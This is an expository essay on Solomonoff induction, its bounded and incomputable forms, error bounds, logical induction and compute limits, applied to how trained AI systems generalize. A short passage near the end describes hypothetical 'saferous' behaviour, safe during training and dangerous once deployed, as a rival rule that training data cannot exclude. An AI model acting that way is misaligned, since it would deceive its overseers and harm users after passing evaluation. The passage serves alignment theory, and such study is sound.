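# Bounded Solomonoff induction as an idealized model of learning, and what it can say about how trained AI systems generalize

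## Solomonoff induction and why it cannot be computed

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical scheme for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by averaging over the programs whose output agrees with the data so far. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, whose *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) based the starting probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a general-purpose computer print it.

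No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Bounded versions limit the programs' length, running time and memory, so they can be computed in principle, but they still require far too much computation in practice. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, still use Solomonoff induction as an informal picture of learning. Training data usually fit several rules, and this picture suggests that a trained system will tend to follow a simple one. Judging that suggestion requires a more precise description of Solomonoff induction.

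### Many rules fit the same data

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, mentions the familiar test question of how to continue the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16. Most people answer 25, using the rule n². But the rule n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) fits equally well, since the added product is zero for the first four terms, and it gives 49 for the fifth. Multiplying the product by a different number can give any fifth term. More data would not narrow the choice to one rule, because the same construction works after a hundred terms or a million.

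Suppose a learner tries to stay neutral by giving equal weight to every string of 0s and 1s of some fixed length. Whatever beginning it observes, half of the strings that still fit continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so its prediction stays at 50:50 and it never learns anything. Machine learning researchers conclude from results of this kind that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, or inductive biases, that serve it well in some circumstances and badly in others. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) starts from this conclusion. Solomonoff proposed a bias broad enough to allow every pattern a computer could produce.

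### Programs, lengths and weights

A hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is a program that prints bits, possibly without end. Measuring a program's length requires a fixed computer to run it on, which serves as the programming language. The theory uses a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right program. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026), the machine reads its program one bit at a time, in one direction, and cannot erase the bits it writes. A program p is minimal for a string x if the machine has read all of p and nothing beyond it when it writes the last bit of x. Without this condition, the same program would be counted again for every string of unread bits added to its end.

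The description length of a string or a rule, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program for it. A million 1s have a short description, because a small loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

All these lengths depend on the universal machine. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, since a program for one machine can run on another with a translator of fixed size. However, Hutter acknowledges that predictions for strings shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary. Sterkenburg adds that for any single sequence, one can choose two machines that make the difference in complexity as large as one likes.

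Solomonoff induction learns by Bayesian updating. The learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight. When data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The new weights are the posterior. A program that prints a definite string gives probability 1 to the bits it prints and 0 to all others, so updating eliminates any such program that got a bit wrong.

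Solomonoff's prior weight for a program of |p| bits is 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves the weight. Adding up the weights of everything that fits a string x gives the universal prior probability of that string:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

The predicted probability that bit b comes next is M(xb)/M(x), where xb stands for x followed by b. The numerator is the total weight of the programs that fit the data and continue with b, and the denominator is the total weight of all the programs that fit the data.

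If the machine's input tape is filled with fair coin tosses, the first |p| tosses spell out the program p with probability 2^(−|p|), so M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Hutter derives the same weights by extending all programs to a common length of l bits and counting every padded program equally. A program of |p| bits has 2^(l−|p|) paddings, so this equal counting gives shorter programs a larger share.

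Some programs print a few bits and then keep running without printing any more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), which makes M a semimeasure. The scheme covers random sources as well as deterministic rules, because a program can use further input bits as coin tosses. Up to a constant factor, M equals a mixture of probabilistic hypotheses, each weighted by 2^(−K).

### Four programs and four bits

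Imagine a universal machine on which only four programs matter. Program A is 2 bits long and prints 0s forever. Program B is 3 bits long and repeats 01. Program C is 4 bits long and repeats 011. Program D is 5 bits long and prints 010 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which sum to 15/32. Dividing each weight by that total gives the first column of weights in the table. The observed bits are 0, 1, 0, 1.

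| Program | Output | Length | Before any data | After 0 | After 01 | After 010 | After 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000000… | 2 | 8/15 | 8/15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 010101… | 3 | 4/15 | 4/15 | 4/7 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| C | 011011… | 4 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 010111… | 5 | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | | | 0 | 7/15 | 2/7 | 1 | 1/5 |

The first bit is 0, which rules out none of the four programs because they all print it. The vote then slightly favors another 0, because A, the shortest program, predicts 0 and has more than half the weight. The second bit is 1, which rules out A. The third bit rules out C. The fourth rules out neither B nor D, since both print it.

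After four bits, two programs remain, B and D. They have made identical predictions since the second column but predict different fifth bits. B has four times the weight of D only because it is two bits shorter, so the mixture gives a probability of 4/5 that the next bit is 0.

### How much a mixture can lose

The main theorem about mixtures of this kind measures error by log loss and has a very short proof. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred has a loss of −log2 q bits, so the loss is zero when q is 1, one bit when q is 1/2, and two bits when q is 1/4. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply to the probability of the whole string, the total loss on a string is −log2 of the probability the predictor gave it.

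Now let a mixture ξ combine hypotheses μ₁, μ₂ and so on with prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on, so that ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x). No term in the sum is negative. For any single hypothesis j, therefore,

ξ(x) ≥ wⱼ μⱼ(x), and hence −log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 μⱼ(x) − log2 wⱼ.

The mixture assigns every string at least wⱼ times the probability that hypothesis j assigns it, where wⱼ is the prior weight of hypothesis j. This is called the dominance property. It implies that the mixture's total log loss on any string, however long, exceeds that of hypothesis j by at most −log2 wⱼ, which is the error bound.

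In the example, B starts with weight 4/15. If the sequence alternates forever, the mixture can lose at most −log2(4/15), or about 1.91 bits, in total. It loses 1.10 bits on the second bit, 0.49 on the third and 0.32 on the fifth, which reaches the limit, so it loses nothing after that. If D were the true rule, the total would be 3.91 bits, two more, because D is two bits longer than B.

If a program prints the entire sequence, M's total log loss is at most the program's length in bits, even if the sequence is infinite. With a 1,000-bit program, M can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, because each such prediction adds at least one bit of loss. Hutter proves a corresponding bound for random sources: if the source is computable and has description length K, the expected squared Hellinger distance between M's probabilities and the true ones, summed over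 all time, is at most K ln 2. The squared Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

These bounds limit only the total error. Hutter notes that they guarantee nothing about the next prediction after a given number of observations. In his analysis of a long run of 1s, the probability M gives to a 0 after n of them is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This is tiny for most n but much larger when n has a short description, as 2^20 does. The bound on the total can also be too loose to be informative. For a stream of identical pictures of a million bits each, it allows nearly a million errors, although a sharper theorem that takes the first picture as given allows only a small constant number.

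On Sterkenburg's account, favouring short programs contributes less to this success than the literature sometimes implies. Dominance is enough for convergence in the long run, and it requires only that each hypothesis have some positive weight. Hutter's reply, in effect, concerns the size of the constant. If a short program can compute a rival prior, that prior's bound beats the universal one by at most a fixed number of bits. Both points are right, and together they suggest making only modest claims about the value of simplicity. A preference for short programs keeps the total error small when the truth has a short program on the chosen machine, but the theorem does not establish whether it has one.

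### Why no algorithm can produce the predictions

The obvious way to calculate M(x) is to run every program and check which outputs begin with x. Some programs quickly print x, and others soon print a wrong bit. The difficulty is that some print part of x and keep running, and they might print the next bit in a minute, in a million years, or never.

No general method can determine whether any given program eventually stops, a question known as the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always do this. We could then write a new program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that it stops and stopping if H predicts that it loops. H's prediction is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. A reliable test for whether a program will ever print another bit would lead to the same contradiction.

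One can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in rotation for more and more steps and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far. This total never falls and converges on M(x), but nobody can tell at any stage how much weight is still missing. The estimate of a prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as both grow. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes predictions as only limit-computable in general, meaning that a calculation converges on them, but at no known rate.

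The halting problem rules out this particular calculation, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam rules out every other one. Putnam published it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction, and Sterkenburg gives a simplified version. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. Because the predictor is computable, the sequence is too, so a program of finite length prints it perfectly. Yet the predictor never gives the correct bit more than an even chance, so it incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step, forever.

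Laplace's rule, a simple predictor, illustrates Putnam's construction. It estimates the chance that the next bit is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). The first estimate is 1/2, and ties are broken by choosing 0, so the sequence starts with 0. The estimate then drops to 1/3, so the next bit is 1. It returns to 1/2, so the next bit is 0, then falls to 2/5, so the next is 1. The result is 010101…, a simple alternating pattern that Laplace's rule never predicts better than a coin toss. A programmer could add a special test for alternation, but that would make a new computable predictor, and Putnam's construction would produce a new sequence to defeat it.

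So no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. Since M does succeed on all of them, by the error bound, no algorithm can produce M's predictions.

Restricting the mixture to hypotheses that never stall does not make it computable. No algorithm can list exactly those hypotheses, again for a diagonal reason: a complete list would let one compute a hypothesis that differs from every entry. Leonid Levin therefore included programs that may stall, which is why M is a semimeasure. An algorithm can list this larger class, and the mixture over it is itself a member of the class.

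But the predictions themselves cannot be reliably approximated from below. If they could, one could construct a computable sequence on which the predictor goes wrong infinitely often. One would write 1s until the estimate for a further 1 passes one half, which must happen because the all-1s sequence is computable, then write a 0 and repeat the process.

Kusum explains that the gap reappears even for a machine with access to any deterministic oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can. Reflective oracles do close the gap. They may answer at random, but only when a definite answer would produce a contradiction. They are a theoretical device and do not change Putnam's conclusion about ordinary computers.

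Solomonoff insisted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* in 2009 that incomputability does not prevent practical use of Solomonoff induction, and researchers who follow him treat it as a gold standard to approximate. Sterkenburg is unconvinced, because anyone who uses an approximation has to stop calculating at some point and issue a prediction. If an algorithm decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. He adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, given a suitably contrived universal machine and suitable limits. If he is right, calling a learner an approximation conveys very little until someone specifies the machine and the limits.

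### Neural networks and their training

The learners that alignment researchers worry about are neural networks, which are functions made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a language model, the final layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, so the network is a sequence predictor in the sense used above.

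The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and large language models have billions of them. The parameters and the fixed layout of the units together determine which function the network computes. Different parameter settings can produce the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections doesn't change the output.

Gradient training starts with random parameter values and measures the network's error on training data, often with the same log loss that appears in the mixture theorem. It then calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the error, changes them all slightly, and repeats these steps many times. It ends with a single setting of the parameters. It never lists programs, measures their lengths or keeps a weight for each program.

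Out-of-distribution generalization is how a learner behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Programs B and D from the example show why this behavior is hard to predict. If the designer wants alternation, B is the intended rule and D is a rival rule, but a learner that had settled on D would still get all four training bits right. The error bound offers limited reassurance because it applies to a predictor that sees the correct answer after every bit and keeps updating. A network whose training has ended gets no such correction, and its first prediction in a new situation may be the one that matters.

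## Limits on length, time and memory, and what they guarantee

Sterkenburg argues that calling a learner an approximation to Solomonoff induction conveys little unless the machine and limits are specified. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) specifies them for a common kind of learning task, in which each input is a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. An input might encode a photograph, for example, and its label might record whether the photograph shows a cat. For each new input, the learner must give a probability that the label is 1, using the correct labels of all the earlier inputs.

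The hypotheses are all the programs of exactly T bits, and each starts with the same weight, 2^(−T). To make a prediction with a program, the universal machine copies the input into its working memory, runs the program, and reads the printed digits as a probability. The machine halts after t steps, or earlier if the program would use more than s cells of memory. No program has access to earlier inputs or labels, so learning happens only through changes to the weights. There are 2^T programs and each runs for at most t steps, so the calculation always ends, which avoids the halting problem.

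These programs give probabilities, so a program that gives the correct label a probability of 1/10 loses nine tenths of its weight but stays in the collection. Programs A to D in the earlier example printed definite bits, and a single wrong bit eliminated a program. With a finite collection and noisy labels, that rule could eliminate every program, leaving none to make predictions.

### Why equal weights still favor short programs

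The equal weights here apply to programs. Many programs compute the same rule, so a rule computed by more programs gets more weight. The neutral learner instead gave equal weight to every string of data, and it never learned anything.

Suppose programs are T = 100 bits long, and the machine needs to read only 20 bits to get a full description of some rule. The other 80 bits can be anything because the machine never reads them, so 2^80 of the 2^100 programs compute this rule. Their share is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A 30-bit rule leaves 70 bits free and has a share of 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. The 20-bit rule therefore starts with 1,024 times as much weight, although nobody added a preference for short programs. The total length makes no difference as long as both rules fit, because T − 20 free bits out of T always give a share of 2^(−20). Hutter's padding argument for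 the unbounded scheme works the same way.

These shares are minimums. Other programs may compute the same rule by a different method, and they add to its weight.

The cut-offs change a rule's description length, which is now the length of the shortest program that computes the rule within t steps and s cells. For example, a rule might have a 50-bit program that searches through a trillion cases and a 500-bit program that takes a shortcut. If t is a million, only the 500-bit program finishes, so the rule's description length is 500 bits. Among programs that finish, speed doesn't affect a program's weight, whereas a speed prior lowers the weight gradually as running time grows.

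### The error bound

The proof of the error bound is the dominance argument again. Write p(y|x) for the probability that program p gives to label y on input x. Updating multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to the correct label, so the mixture gives a whole run of N labels the probability

P(y₁…y_N) = Σ 2^(−T) · p(y₁|x₁) · … · p(y_N|x_N), summed over all T-bit programs p.

Now take any rule r that some program in the collection computes within the limits, and let C(r) be its description length. At least 2^(T−C(r)) programs compute r. If we keep only those programs in the sum and drop the rest, we get

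P(y₁…y_N) ≥ 2^(−C(r)) · r(y₁|x₁) · … · r(y_N|x_N).

Taking −log2 of both sides turns the products into sums of log losses:

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of r + C(r).

Bushnaq states this as an average over the labels that the source might produce, but the inequality holds for every single run of labels.

Suppose a 200-bit program loses an average of 0.1 bits per label. Over 10,000 labels it loses 1,000 bits, so the mixture loses at most 1,200 bits, or 0.12 per label. Assigning probability 1/2 to every label would lose 10,000 bits. The extra 200 bits are for not knowing in advance which program to use. They don't grow with the data, so they add less to the loss per label as the data accumulate.

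The bound applies to every rule within the limits, so the tightest guarantee comes from the rule with the lowest total. Suppose the collection also contains a cruder 50-bit program that loses 0.3 bits per label.

| Number of labels | Limit from the 50-bit program | Limit from the 200-bit program | Better limit, per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 bits | 210 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 750 | 275 bits | 275 bits | 0.37 bits |
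| 10,000 | 3,050 bits | 1,200 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 300,050 bits | 100,200 bits | 0.10 bits |

Below 750 labels, the crude program gives the better guarantee, because the longer program's lower error does not yet offset its extra 150 bits. Nobody has to choose between the two programs in advance or know how much data will arrive.

In the unbounded scheme, r can be the true source of the labels, provided the source is computable. In the bounded scheme, the true source may need too much time or memory, and then the bound only compares the mixture with a stand-in that fits the limits. The stand-in's loss has two parts, the noise that even the true source could not predict and the error of the approximation. If noise accounts for 0.08 of the 0.1 bits per label in the example, the approximation error adds 0.02 bits per label, or 200 bits after 10,000 labels and 20,000 bits after a million.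 The bounded scheme's excess loss over the true source can therefore keep growing as data arrive, while the unbounded scheme's excess never exceeds a fixed number of bits.

The proof does not show that a good stand-in exists, and Bushnaq thinks some problems probably have none. He observes that people predict a great deal with feasible amounts of computation, but says he does not know why.

### Inputs unlike the earlier ones

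The derivation assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so they can arrive in any order, from a changing source, or from an adversary. This is unusual for a statistical guarantee. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of neural networks, assumes that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so we can infer little from its results about how a classifier trained on outdoor photographs of animals will handle indoor ones. Bushnaq set out to remove that assumption, and he proves a matching bound for Bayesian learning with neural networks.

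However, the guarantee is strong only if some short, fast program labels photographs well in both settings. Suppose the mixture sees 9,000 outdoor photographs and then 1,000 indoor ones. The right-hand side of the inequality includes r's own loss on the indoor photographs. If r relies on grass and sky and loses 3 bits per label indoors, comparing the mixture with r allows it 3,000 bits of loss there. Assuming that a better program exists may be reasonable for animals, but it is a substantial assumption.

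### When the errors fall

The bound limits total error, so it allows a single very bad prediction. Suppose the intended rule takes 200 bits to write and a rival rule takes 170. Both give every training label a probability of 1, so the training data never change the ratio of their weights, which stays at 2^30 to 1 in the rival's favor. On the first input where they disagree, the mixture gives the correct label a probability of about one in a billion and loses about 30 bits. That is within the bound, which allows a total loss of 200 bits when the intended rule is correct.

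The correct label then eliminates the rival, so later disagreements with it add no loss. A less confident rival would spread the same loss over several predictions. If it gave the wrong label a probability of 99% on the unfamiliar inputs, each correction would reduce its weight to 1% of the previous value. The mixture would make about five bad predictions before the intended rule outweighed the rival, and the total loss would again be about 30 bits.

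Many other competing rules may disagree with the intended rule on different inputs. At most 200 predictions can assign the correct label a probability of one half or less, but these can come at any time, even after years of perfect prediction.

Chernov and Hutter (2005), in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, bound the future error of the unbounded scheme by the complexity of the source given the data so far, plus a term that depends on how untypical those data are of the source. Their version of complexity can only fall as the data grow. Past data thus reduce the remaining error to the extent that they help to describe the source. But data on which two rules agree cannot supply the bits that distinguish the rules, so this kind of result does not rule out the 30-bit surprise.

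Another option is to make the predictor less confident when circumstances change. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, compare two ways of using a long history of 0s. A lifelong learner has predicted the whole history, and its probability for a 1 falls toward zero as the history lengthens. A freshly restarted learner can look up the history but begins again with its prior weights, and its probability for a 1 stays above some fixed positive level. The restarted learner loses less if the pattern breaks, but the error allowance applies to each episode separately, so the limit on total error grows with the number of episodes. Restarting would do little about the rival rule above, because that rule had its 30-bit lead before any data arrived.

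The choice of log loss also matters, because log loss rewards a predictor for hedging, while a system that acts often has to commit to one option. Ebtekar and colleagues show that their guarantee fails if we measure error by counting wrong guesses. Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which every guess is wrong, even for a predictor with unlimited computing time. Yet either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would get at least half of that sequence right. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would occur naturally, and they leave the correct bound for other measures of error to future work.

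### Online and frozen predictors

So far the predictions have been online, meaning the predictor receives the correct label after each one. A frozen predictor, such as a neural network in use after training, no longer updates.

A frozen predictor can repeat the 30-bit mistake, because its weights still favor the rival by a billion to one at every later disagreement. A thousand disagreements would add up to a loss of 30,000 bits. The error bound does not rule this out, because its proof depends on updating the weights after every label.

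When the data are independent draws from one distribution, the online bound does give a guarantee for frozen predictors. In the earlier example, the losses on 10,000 labels add up to at most 1,200 bits, so if updating stops at a random point during the run, the expected loss on the next label is at most 0.12 bits. Later data come from the same distribution, so the frozen predictor's expected loss on each later label is also at most 0.12 bits.

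That last step fails if the distribution changes. The bound therefore covers online prediction on any inputs, but it covers frozen prediction only on familiar kinds of input. Alignment researchers are most concerned about frozen predictors given new kinds of input.

### Changing the machine

In the bounded scheme, the choice of universal machine affects running times as well as description lengths. If a program uses memory s and takes t steps on one machine, another machine can imitate it with memory proportional to s and time proportional to t log2 t. A program that takes a million steps on the first machine takes about 20 million, times a constant, on the second. Bushnaq shows that if the second machine's limits leave room for this overhead, the error bound grows only by the length of the program that translates between the machines. If they don't, the original program may drop out of the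 collection and the bound would no longer cover it, which cannot happen in the unbounded scheme.

Bushnaq expects the translator to be short for the machines people would normally consider. Even a fairly long one matters little for total error, since a 1,000-bit translator adds only 0.001 bits per label over a million labels.

The same translator can easily change which of two rules has more weight. With translators of 1,000 bits in each direction, any description length can shift by up to 1,000 bits between machines, so a rule that is 30 bits shorter than its rival on one machine may be 30 bits longer on another. An argument that a trained system will prefer a particular rule because it is simpler therefore needs either a very large difference in length or a reason to favor a particular machine.

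### Whether simplicity does the work

Sterkenburg's doubt about how much a preference for short programs contributes applies here too, because the only fact about the rule r that the proof used was its starting weight. He also points out that exactly the same class of universal priors results if the machine's input comes from other continuous computable distributions instead of fair coin tosses. The weights can then no longer be read straightforwardly as program lengths. He concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer simple explanations, adds to the account.

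The objection is stronger against bounded versions, which are not universal. A bounded version is computable, so if the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, Putnam's construction gives a sequence of labels on which the mixture loses at least one bit per label. A fairly short program can produce these labels, since it needs only the numbers T, t and s and instructions for calculating the mixture. But the program has to run the entire mixture, which takes far more than t steps, so it is not one of the hypotheses.

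Sterkenburg infers that advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it does not help to add that they should be weighted by simplicity, because every predictor favors short descriptions in some language. He also draws on a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed for defenders of the theory. Two computable approximations need not converge, so defenders cannot answer the worry about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations and also answer the worry about the choice of machine by pointing to long-run convergence.

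Simplicity still has one function in the bounded scheme, which is to determine which rules are allowed less error. The starting weights of all the rules add up to one, so a prior that allows less error for some rules must allow more for others. Giving every T-bit program equal weight allows less error for rules with short, fast programs on the chosen machine. This works well if such rules are common among the problems the learner will face, and poorly otherwise.

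Using the past success of simple rules to justify a bias toward them is circular, because it already assumes some bias about problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by treating each past problem as a data point in a larger learning problem, in which the task is to guess what the next problem will be like. The counting argument against the neutral learner applies again at this higher level.

Ebtekar and colleagues base their own defense on accessibility instead of absolute simplicity, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A predictor is accessible to someone who can specify it briefly using the information they already have. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but a short command retrieves it on a computer with an internet connection. They represent this background information as an extra tape, q, which the universal machine can read. The tape might hold programming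 languages, software libraries or the parameters of a trained network, and a program can use any of them by including a short pointer. This also makes the choice of machine less important, because someone with access to a more suitable machine can put an interpreter for it on the tape.

Their main theorem compares the universal predictor with access to q, written M^q, with any rival predictor p on any data x. Up to a constant,

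loss of M^q on x − loss of p on x ≤ MI^q(p : x).

The right-hand side is the algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits M^q would save on x if it also had p's code on its tape. A universal predictor with p's code does at least as well as p, up to a constant, and adding q to its tape cannot make it much worse. So p's advantage over M^q is at most what M^q would gain from having p's code. If a stock-market predictor beats M^q by 500 bits, its code must contain roughly 500 or more bits of information that q lacks about the coming prices.

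Another theorem shows that a program, even one that uses random numbers, can create on average no more information about x than its own length, up to a constant. So a researcher who starts with the information in q has no reliable way to write a predictor that does much better than M^q without obtaining new information. The mutual information can also be much smaller than the description length in the older bound. For example, a program that contains a long string of random digits has a large description length, but those digits carry almost no information about the data.

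This is a good answer to the question of which machine to use, and it does not require the world to be simple. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that M^q may predict badly and claim only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better. But their proof relies on dominance, as Sterkenburg would expect, and they use program length only to judge which alternatives are realistic. The theorem also assumes unlimited computing time, and their analysis leaves out the trade-off between time and data. The theorem does not justify using a bounded version, which a short but slow program can beat by any margin on the sequence described above.

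The theorem does not single out the intended rule either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a condition that holds throughout training and fails once the system is in use. They call behavior "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous afterward. Safe training examples fit "safe" and "saferous" equally well. "Safe" probably has the shorter description, since "saferous" must also specify the condition, but the theorem does not establish this.

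### Keeping up with every predictor of a given speed

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the term "bounded Solomonoff induction" for a different problem. His predictor has the complete code of the source it is predicting but too little time to run it, and the time limit grows with each question. In Bushnaq's scheme, the source of the labels is unknown and the limits are fixed.

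The source is a program E that answers question number n with 0 or 1. Given a fast-growing function A(n), the predictor may take time proportional to A(n)² on question n, and it must do as well as every predictor that takes time proportional to A(n). Garrabrant distinguished three levels of difficulty, according to how long E takes.

At level 1, E answers question n within A(n+1) steps. The function A grows so fast that A(n+1) is far larger than A(n)², which is roughly the predictor's time limit, so the predictor can calculate all the earlier answers but not the current one. If A(n) is 2^(3^n), for example, E may take 2^81 steps to answer question 3, and the predictor has only about 2^54. The answers to questions 1 and 2 take at most 2^27 steps each, well within that limit. Past answers are therefore always available, as in online prediction, and Garrabrant considered this level almost completely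 solved.

At level 2, E answers every question eventually, but the time it takes can exceed any limit set by A. The predictor may face thousands of later questions before it gets the answer to an early one. At level 3, E may never answer some questions, and the predictor is scored only on those it does answer. Garrabrant cared most about a level 3 example in which E searches for a proof or disproof of statement n. E outputs 1 if there is a proof, outputs 0 if there is a disproof, and otherwise runs forever.

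Level 2 is much harder than level 1 because, if a thousand questions depend on the same unresolved fact, a predictor can get all of them wrong before the first correction arrives. This problem also affects frozen predictors. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) found that when feedback can take arbitrarily long, consistency is impossible in general, and even an optimal forecaster's average regret (its extra loss compared with its competitors) might not go to zero. Their algorithm scores forecasters only on widely spaced, independent predictions, so that one unresolved fact cannot count a thousand times. It converges on the best possible predictions, but they could give only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

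*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the comparison of losses with a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the predictor buys and sells shares at a price equal to its probability for the statement. The predictor is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a finite amount. Polynomial time means that the strategy's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Intuitively, if the predictor kept missing a pattern, traders who noticed it would keep making money.

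Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a computable algorithm that passes this test. It learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood among statements, often long before it has the resources to check them. These include statements about the outputs of long computations, the kind of question that made level 2 difficult. When the truth of successive statements looks random, the algorithm learns to make predictions using suitable statistical summaries.

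According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), logical inductors also perform universal empirical induction, given enough time to think. This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because no computable schedule can specify how much time is enough. The trading criterion concerns long-run profits, so it provides no equivalent of the earlier example's 1,200-bit limit, which applies to a definite number of labels.

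## Why no version can be run in practice

The bounded scheme contains 2^T programs, and each may run for t steps, so running them all to make a single prediction takes up to 2^T × t steps. The number of programs is the main problem, because it doubles with every extra bit of program length.

The research institute Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Suppose we use that many operations for one prediction, allow each program a million steps, and count each step as one operation. We can then run 5 × 10^20 programs. That covers every 68-bit program, which is shorter than nine characters of ordinary text, but not every 69-bit program.

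Changing these assumptions makes little difference. Equating a step of a universal machine with an arithmetic operation on a chip could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still change the answer by only ten bits. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days, but gives no count of operations. If that run used a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4, it would add fewer than seven bits. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which adds 2.3 bits a year. At that rate, the 200-bit programs in the earlier examples would come within reach in about 57 years.

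These figures also leave out the earlier data. The computer must either store a separate weight for every program or recover each weight by rerunning the program on all the earlier inputs. If it reruns them, the same budget covers only 55-bit programs for a prediction after 10,000 labels. Rerunning saves memory because the programs can reuse the same cells. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, note that an algorithm can compute a version of M limited to memory S using only memory proportional to S, but may need time 2^S.

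### A predictor must be slower than its competitors

Putnam's construction limits how fast any method can make these predictions, including cleverer methods that might be much faster than brute force.

Suppose a predictor P takes u(N) steps to predict the first N bits of a sequence, and we want it to match every program that prints N bits within t(N) steps. A program can print the first N bits of Putnam's sequence against P by running P, which takes u(N) steps plus some bookkeeping. If it finishes within t(N) steps, it is one of the programs P has to match. But it makes no errors on this sequence, while P loses at least N bits. So P can match all of these programs only if u(N) plus the bookkeeping exceeds t(N).

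This argument alone does not imply an exponential running time. It would allow a predictor that takes twice as long as its competitors, or the square of their time, as in the easiest of Garrabrant's three problems. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) discusses a polynomial-time predictor that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. It handles sources whose probabilities a program can calculate within a fixed polynomial time limit, provided the program's length in bits grows only as the logarithm of the amount of data. After a million observations, for example, the length limit might be 20 bits, and there are only about a million 20-bit programs. Reaching 30 bits would then take a billion observations. The user has to fix both limits in advance, and the predictor may fail on sources outside them.

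Nobody has proved that universal prediction within a time limit must take an exponential amount of computation. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, point out that it would be easy if P = NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but they have no proof. Any argument that universal prediction is infeasible therefore needs an unproven assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

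### Charging programs for time

A fixed time limit excludes a program that needs even one step too many, however short the program is. Levin proposed a search that has no fixed limit and gives longer programs less time. In phase i, the computer runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's time, and each new phase doubles it. There are 2^k programs of length k, so the programs of each length take 2^i steps in total, and the whole phase takes i × 2^i steps.

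A program that needs t steps to print x first finishes in phase |p| + log2 t, rounded up. The smallest value of this sum is Levin's measure of complexity:

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log2 t(p, x)), taken over the programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Each doubling of running time costs one bit, which is a low price. Take the earlier example of a 50-bit program that searches a trillion cases and a 500-bit shortcut. If each case takes one step, the slow program costs 50 + 40 = 90. If the fast one finishes in a million steps, it costs 500 + 20 = 520. Levin's measure still strongly favors the slow program.

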